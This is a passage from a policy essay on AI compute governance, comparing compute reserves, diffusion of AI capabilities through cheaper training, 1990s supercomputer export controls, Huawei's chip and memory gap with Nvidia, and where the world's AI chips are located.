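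They describe two ways to do it. A quota would limit how many AI chips manufacturers could make each year, but it would raise prices and discourage investment in factories. With a compute reserve, one or more governments would buy most of the newest chips and release them gradually. If progress seemed too fast at a six-monthly review, for example, the reserve might fill only half of each order and keep the rest for at least six more months. Manufacturers would still have a reason to expand, but governments would need a great deal of money, and the stored chips would lose value. They add that power over the pace of a whole field is something "society rarely entrusts to policymakers".

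A register of chips would help with either aim, but a policy that achieves one can defeat the other. When factories are at full capacity, a ban on sales to China does not reduce chip production. The chips go to American and allied buyers instead, which widens the American lead and may speed up the most advanced developers. A worldwide quota would slow those developers, but it would also hold back the American growth that IFP wants to protect.

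Using export controls to hold China back can also make it harder to slow AI everywhere later. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls might push China into building a complete supply chain of its own. If that happened, an agreement to slow AI everywhere could no longer rely on ASML, TSMC and three memory companies, and would need China's cooperation.

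## The view that control buys time and society must prepare for spread

Some researchers expect chip controls to limit access to any given level of AI ability for a while, then fail as training gets cheaper. They care most about what governments and companies do before then. Much of the theory comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Lennart Heim also co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues in favour of compute governance, so the two positions overlap.

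### How cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" for the relation between what a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model:

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

The price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines what performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, so the same performance costs less. In 2017, training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price.

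These gains make a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect, and Yudkowsky's point 4 relies on it. The gains also have a performance effect, which is that a fixed budget achieves more. Because this benefits the richest developers as well, the leader has usually gone well past a given level by the time a weaker developer reaches it.

A worked example shows both. Suppose a dangerous ability, X, would cost $1 billion to train at today's efficiency. Efficiency rises fourfold a year, threefold from better methods and the rest from cheaper chips, though measured rates vary widely. A leading laboratory spends $250 million on a training run, a mid-sized company $16 million and a small group $1 million, and none of them changes its budget. The last three columns give what each budget buys, as a multiple of what X requires:

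| Year | Cost of X | Laboratory | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 1 | $250 million | 1 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| 3 | $15.6 million | 16 | 1.02 | 0.064 |
| 5 | $980,000 | 256 | 16.4 | 1.02 |

The laboratory reaches X after one year, the company after three and the small group after five. When the small group reaches X, the laboratory's unchanged budget buys 256 times as much effective compute as X requires.

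Faster progress shortens the gap, as in the waiting-time model. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the laboratory would reach X 14 months before the company, instead of about two years.

In practice, leaders raise their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. If the laboratory in the example had spent $1 billion from the start, it would have had X immediately, three years before the company. Leaders also keep methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

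However, the wait drops to almost nothing if the leader publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. Extra compute also stops helping once performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with 250 times the compute can improve on them only slightly.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

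Pilz and colleagues expect most of the dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, because these abilities probably require high-performing general-purpose models. Specialised biological models that need little compute are an exception. A developer may not know that its model is dangerous, and some abilities may be discovered only after the public has access. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they learn. If the laboratory in the example took a year to discover that its model could break into power grids, grid operators would have only one year left to prepare before the company could train such a model.

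The leader's more capable model can help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws so that engineers can fix them before a weaker model finds them. Even near a performance ceiling, when rivals' models are about as good, a rich developer can run many more copies at once.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that terrorists could use advanced AI to kill very large numbers of people, but she doesn't think the answer is to keep such models from them indefinitely.

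Toner argues that the usefulness of compute controls depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government can find out who is building the most capable models by watching the largest clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and the compute needed for that keeps falling. Export controls can't stop anyone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement". Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

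She applies this to the comparison with uranium. If a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment every year, inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a stable physical bottleneck.

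Toner still sees value in the existing lag of months or years between a private frontier model and an openly available equivalent, because it gives defenders time. They could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, or build the abilities of new models into widely used defensive software. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work on many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. In her view, the period for preparing defenses against known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them.

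Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting which AI systems exist and how far they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such limits block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want society to adapt as well, by reducing the expected harm from AI abilities that have already spread. Measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a hospital facing computer attacks, criminal penalties might deter some attackers, up-to-date software might keep others out, and offline backups would help the hospital recover.

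Some supporters of this position don't expect AI to transform society overnight. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond alignment and non-proliferation. They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change limits the speed of AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress does.

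That last claim is less reassuring for defence than for the economy. An attacker may need only one working copy of a model, while defence may depend on thousands of hospitals and utilities changing how they work. If they adapt slowly, a two-year buffer may be too short.

### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

American officials have tried to control computing power before, by restricting exports of supercomputers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons and break codes. Exporters needed a licence for computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). But ordinary processors kept getting faster, so officials repeatedly raised the threshold.

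GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, followed the changes in a series of reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) covers the revision of 1996, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) the move to 28,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) the move to 190,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, fill in the other steps. From 1996 the figures apply to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India:

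| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The 1996 limit for military buyers was only 2,000 MTOPS, but by 1999 the Bureau of Industry and Security was reporting that American companies planned to sell single chips faster than that within months. In 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That was at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

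*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, sets out when such controls make sense. Some important military task must require fast computers, a country of concern must be capable of carrying it out, and there must be a practical way to control the machines. Whether a machine could be controlled depended on its power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many were sold, and through which channels. Goodman and colleagues judged that control became impractical about two years after a machine went on open sale. By then, owners were replacing it with newer models and the manufacturer might no longer know where the old one went.

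By this test, computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995, and the authors expected that limit to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research tasks required speeds starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations required speeds starting at about 10,000. A useful threshold had to lie above the speeds officials could no longer control and below those the tasks required, and that range was about to disappear for many tasks. In a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

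Buyers could also link slower machines together. In 2000, when the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and it called the control system ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters, although running them was harder than building them.

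The government probably relaxed the controls sooner than the technology required, because it relied on information from an industry that wanted to export. GAO found that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence for where they drew the line. Their estimate of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and they did not calculate what control would cost. GAO's own enquiries in 1998 suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. When the government raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, it named ten companies that it expected to sell machines that fast by early 2002. GAO asked all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them.

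The comparison with AI chips is imperfect because people could build the clusters of the 1990s from ordinary processors and commercial network equipment, while large AI training runs need specialised chips and memory that only a few companies can make. However, Nvidia has sold millions of H100s and H200s, far more than the several thousand units at which Goodman and colleagues thought tracking became difficult.

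A weapons calculation that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed about that much a few years later, so ordinary computers eventually became fast enough to run it. The largest AI training runs use ever more compute, which gives governments a better chance of keeping those runs within reach of their controls. But access to a fixed AI ability is harder to control than supercomputing was, because the compute required falls while ordinary hardware gets faster.

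### Abilities that may have no adequate defence

Time to prepare is of little use if no preparation would work, a possibility that Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, particularly in biotechnology. Even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Developers also can't rely on an AI for defence if nobody can control it. A responsible leading developer might decline to deploy such an AI, but others could build one later, as Yudkowsky argues.

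One reply is that a defence can work without using AI or directly undoing the attack. Somebody with instructions for making a pathogen still needs DNA and laboratory equipment, and governments can restrict access to both. Protective equipment can help against a new disease before anyone has a drug for it. These measures make an attack harder or less deadly, but they can't guarantee that every attack will fail.

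Toner replies that the lack of a good defence doesn't make permanent restriction feasible. Restrictions on a given level of AI ability would still become more invasive and less effective each year, so she thinks effort spent on adaptation is likely to do more good. She admits that adaptation may not be enough if the buffer is very short or several threats arrive at once. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines smarter than humans, because it has no experience of such a problem.

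For abilities that strongly favour attackers or make a model uncontrollable, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare restrictions in advance, possibly including moratoria on particular areas of research. Leading developers could also agree to pause, which is most likely to work while few others have the ability. A longer pause might require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. Pilz and colleagues warn that full control "may remain an elusive goal" even with these measures.

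## The view that export controls speed up rivals, and the record of China's chip industry

Some critics argue that chip controls speed up the rivals they are meant to slow down, because a country that can't buy American chips will build its own. The best-known of these critics are Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from more sales to China, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

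### The case for selling chips to China

Much of the argument concerns software. Nvidia's customers program its chips through a platform called CUDA, and moving a large model to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes so much engineering that few companies would do it by choice. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, their programs and models stay tied to American hardware. If they lose access, they have to switch to CANN, and afterwards they need Nvidia much less. Huang has called the shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

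Huang also argues that the controls finance Huawei. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes him telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". Huang has repeatedly complained that Washington forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion. Sacks made a similar case in 2025. He wanted to let China buy chips somewhat behind America's best, so that Huawei would not have the whole Chinese market to grow in.

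Finally, sales to China help pay for Nvidia's research. Huang says national security comes first, but America should also "compete and grow our technology industry and maximize our exports".

The point about research is weak while chips are scarce. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2025, it sold no H20s in China, the country it designed that weakened chip for. H20 sales fell by $4 billion, but data-centre computing revenue was still $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI reports that memory is now so scarce that Nvidia is cutting the amount in next year's flagship chip. A company in that position can usually sell elsewhere what it can't sell in China. Lost sales would do more damage if demand fell and factories had spare capacity.

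Another objection to export controls is that they can concentrate power in Washington, and this applies even if no rival ever catches up. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American companies or technology, so a worldwide licensing system would let US officials decide which countries can build large data centres. They could use that power to extract trade concessions or punish a government they dislike. The Biden administration came close to such a system in January 2025 with a rule that capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Restricting only a few adversaries concentrates less power but makes it easier for those adversaries to buy chips through third countries.

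Governments that dislike depending on Washington have a reason to want a second supplier, which strengthens Huang's argument. Huawei can't be that supplier yet. Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

If the controls have created a strong competitor, Huawei's output should show it. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) gives these estimates:

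| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

Huawei nearly doubled its production in a year, but its 2026 chips combined provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and they average about 0.6 H100 equivalents each, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

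This measure leaves out memory speed, where Huawei does better. The faster version of the new chip, the 950DT, moves 4 TB per second, slightly more than an H100. Epoch AI assumed it costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, which would give the two chips equal memory speed per dollar. But in September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) put the 950DT's price at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. At that price, a buyer gets roughly half as much memory speed per dollar as from a B300, and less than a sixth as much 4-bit computing.

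Counting individual chips may also understate what Huawei can do. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, the commentator Liao argues that China doesn't need chips as good as Nvidia's if it can connect enough weaker ones into one effective system. Huawei already links 384 chips with its fastest connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026.

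Those 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once. In Huawei's largest system, data for a distant chip passes through several layers of shared connections, which can become congested. Good software can reduce this congestion by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well its 8,192 chips work together.

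### Why memory is the limit now

China can make many more AI processors than it can supply with fast memory. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year. Making millions of Ascend processor dies a month would take no more than 20,000 of those wafers.

The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had prepared by stockpiling about 13 million stacks of it. Huawei used much of this in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. The memory that Huawei could get therefore determined which chips it made in 2026:

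| Chip | Memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for work that needs less memory speed, such as reading a user's prompt. The model can process many of the prompt's tokens at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it fetches the parameters. When the model writes its answer, the chip must fetch the parameters again for every token, and slow memory leaves the arithmetic units idle.

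News from the autumn suggests that the figure for Chinese HBM is too high. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a late-October Reuters report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. A month later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were produced, Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100e, to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

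Huawei doesn't seem to expect its memory shortage to ease soon. It has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites The Information for this, which relied on anonymous smugglers and customers. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

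### Why weaker chips become the limit from about 2028

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, and divided its gap with Nvidia into two parts:

**gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte**

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
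| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

These gaps are much larger than the 25-fold gap in actual output because they leave out stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. The projected memory gap narrows because analysts expect CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and to waste fewer of them. But each gigabyte will support much less computing in a Huawei chip than in an Nvidia one. Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

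Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Huawei still plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. If it succeeds, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

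Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of processor circuits. It first used the technique in a phone chip in 2026 and reports fitting 54% more transistors in the same area. By 2031, it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors made with a much finer process in 2028.

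Stacking comes later for AI chips because they are large. Epoch AI gives the example of phone chips that measure 137 square millimetres, 70% of which work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work. A stack needs two good chips, so about half of the phone chip stacks would work, but only about 1% of the stacks of larger chips. Stacking also traps heat, and an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone chip.

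The projections are uncertain, but the gap is so large that even big errors would not change the conclusion. If Huawei relies only on Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028, even at the extremes of the projected ranges. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls that much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

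The forecast could still be too low. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented an accelerated version of its plans in September 2026. But bringing a design forward doesn't produce more memory, so it would help most once the memory shortage eases.

Epoch AI roughly calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. This is at most 18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028, but about as much as all the AI chips the world had bought by the end of 2025. An American government that wants to stay ahead could accept Huawei's output because it is far below Nvidia's, but supporters of a worldwide limit would have to account for the total.

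### A check from satellite images

Estimates of chip production rely heavily on assumptions about factories and memory. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye instead studied China's computing power by using high-resolution satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. The buildings in one of the campus's three zones looked almost the same as the others but had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

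That left four buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and a cloud of water vapour suggested that the cooling was running, and the researchers concluded that three buildings were in operation. They then used Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened to estimate that the chips inside were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

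Horinger's estimated capacity was about 7% of that of America's Colossus 2 at the time of writing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page has since raised the figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the share to about 5.5%. The uncertainty range for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, is between 2% and 10% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects the Horinger campus to reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028, when one more building should open.

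Satellite images don't show the chips, so the estimate still depends on the sales figures. A single campus could also be unrepresentative, but Cottier and Bye looked for larger AI sites across China's main data-centre regions and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed it.

The controls have not put a training run of 10^26 FLOP out of China's reach. Horinger, though small compared with the largest American sites, could complete one in about 36 days if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Chinese software may not reach 40% across so many chips, but at 20% the run would still take less than three months.

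Chinese developers are planning and opening larger sites. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a data centre that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about as much computing power as Horinger has now. People who spoke to Bloomberg said it intends to use the chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

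### Huawei's gains inside China

Huang's prediction has been much more accurate on market share. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these figures from the market researcher IDC in October. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments from a year earlier.

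Nvidia still leads Huawei in China's AI-chip market, 34% to 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), though several articles describe Huawei as having overtaken it. IDC doesn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted, so the shares are a poor guide to computing power. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers together have passed half of the market, but that Nvidia still leads in training the most capable models.

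The American controls are only part of the reason Chinese companies are switching to domestic chips. By the time Huang had persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips instead. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200, apparently because it wanted semiconductor independence. This weakens the case for selling, because Washington can't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia if their own government wants them to switch.

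Huang's argument is stronger on software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But in April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it had optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

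According to Epoch AI, the controls could help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading developers kept pushing it to its limits and exposing faults. The shortage of Nvidia chips now makes Chinese developers do the same for Huawei's, and they may share more about their models with Huawei than American companies share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process has only begun, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

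China is also developing its own chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines to be ready for production before 2030. SMIC is adding capacity with its older machines, and SemiAnalysis forecast that it would reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027.

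### How much the controls added

China wanted its own chip industry long before the broad American controls of October 2022. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan set a target of meeting 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025. Huawei released its CANN software in 2018 and its first large AI training chip in 2019. Huawei would therefore have made some of its progress even without the 2022 controls. But the years before 2022 are an imperfect guide to what it would have done without any American restrictions, because the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

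CXMT's HBM3E is the clearest sign that the controls have hastened Chinese production. CXMT throws away or reworks at least 70% of its chips, and its product costs more and performs worse than the Korean version, so it would have few customers in an open market. It has customers because Chinese companies can't legally buy from SK Hynix. But the same restriction has left those companies short of memory. China is probably making HBM sooner, but has less of it in total, than it would without the controls.

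The two effects come from different kinds of control. A ban on finished Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, revenue and software testers. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can build for those customers. For now the limits on supply matter more, because Huawei already sells everything it makes. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. More customers can't increase Huawei's output until it has more memory, although the higher prices they pay could finance factories later.

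For the same reason, American sales would at first mostly add to China's computing power, without taking much business from Huawei. One million H200s would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei is making in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei is falling further behind. It expects the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Sales would have to slow Huawei considerably in later years to make up for the computing power China gained immediately.

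But a lead in chips has not brought an equal lead in AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates a group it calls the G7+ as dominant over China in semiconductors but level with it in AI models. If Chinese developers can stay close with far fewer chips, the controls gain less time than the hardware figures suggest, and Huang's worry about a lasting loss of customers matters more.

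CXMT's progress will be an early test of the view that export controls speed up rivals. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT will use about 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027. If CXMT uses many more, or gets close to SK Hynix's yields by then, the controls will have created a serious memory maker faster than their supporters expected. For the view to hold, Huawei's output would also have to rise well above 4% of Nvidia's without foreign memory, since Chinese production can grow and still fall further behind.

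To find out how much of that growth the controls caused, researchers would need to see what Chinese companies do when they can choose chips freely. If Beijing let them buy H200s in quantity and Huawei then cut its investment, or developers stopped adapting their models to Ascend chips, this would be strong evidence that selling chips to China slows its own chip industry. If Huawei and CXMT kept expanding at the same rate, the main effect of the sales would be to give China more computing power. The reopening of H200 sales could have been a fair test, but Beijing has so far prevented that by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

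## Where the world's AI chips are and whether scattered chips can be combined

The four views disagree on six factual questions: where AI chips are, how fast training methods spread, how much computing power better methods save, whether export controls work, whether governments can track chips after they are sold, and what a worldwide limit would require. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the premise that chips outside a few large data centres can train an advanced model, separately or together.

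### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It started from chip sales and assigned the chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google alone with about a quarter, or 5 million H100e. The 71% and 72% figures measure different things, because the five companies also have data centres abroad and other firms own chips in America.

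The companies that train the best-known models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
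| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by then totalled about 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million were running. On these figures, the five developers used less than two fifths of the running total. The rest was used for tasks such as choosing posts for Instagram feeds and running smaller developers' models. Chips can also change users quickly. In 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic.

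These distinctions explain much of the disagreement about China. Suppose a Chinese developer rents an H100 in Malaysia from an American cloud company. The chip counts toward Malaysia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, half the customs-based figure. That share excludes smuggled chips, which would raise it to a little over 8% on Epoch AI's median estimate. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes.

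The computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad could be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that one Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, more than three times as many as Huawei's Horinger campus, but Epoch AI doesn't list the site's users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Data on sites inside China are also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

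The AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If the total stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a university or small country that holds 1% of it and buys nothing will have 0.15% after two years. The record for the largest AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

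### What a small holding can train

Manufacturers sell tens of millions of gaming cards in a typical year, though most are much weaker than Nvidia's RTX 5090. An RTX 5090 has 42% of the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so about 47 million of them would match all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The world's gaming cards have a lot of raw speed in total, but it is spread over millions of homes.

The following table uses the earlier assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak speed:

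| Holding | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| University cluster of 256 H100s | 256 | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 RTX 5090s | 4,200 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 |

Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 gaming cards would come fairly close to the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP needed to train a model like GPT-4, which led the field in 2023. But they would probably run much slower than that, because they have too little memory and no direct links to each other. At 10% of peak, they would manage about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would also draw almost 6 megawatts, far more than a home can supply.

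The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10,000 cards would need more than nine years to match it, even running at 40% of their peak speed. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use closer to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

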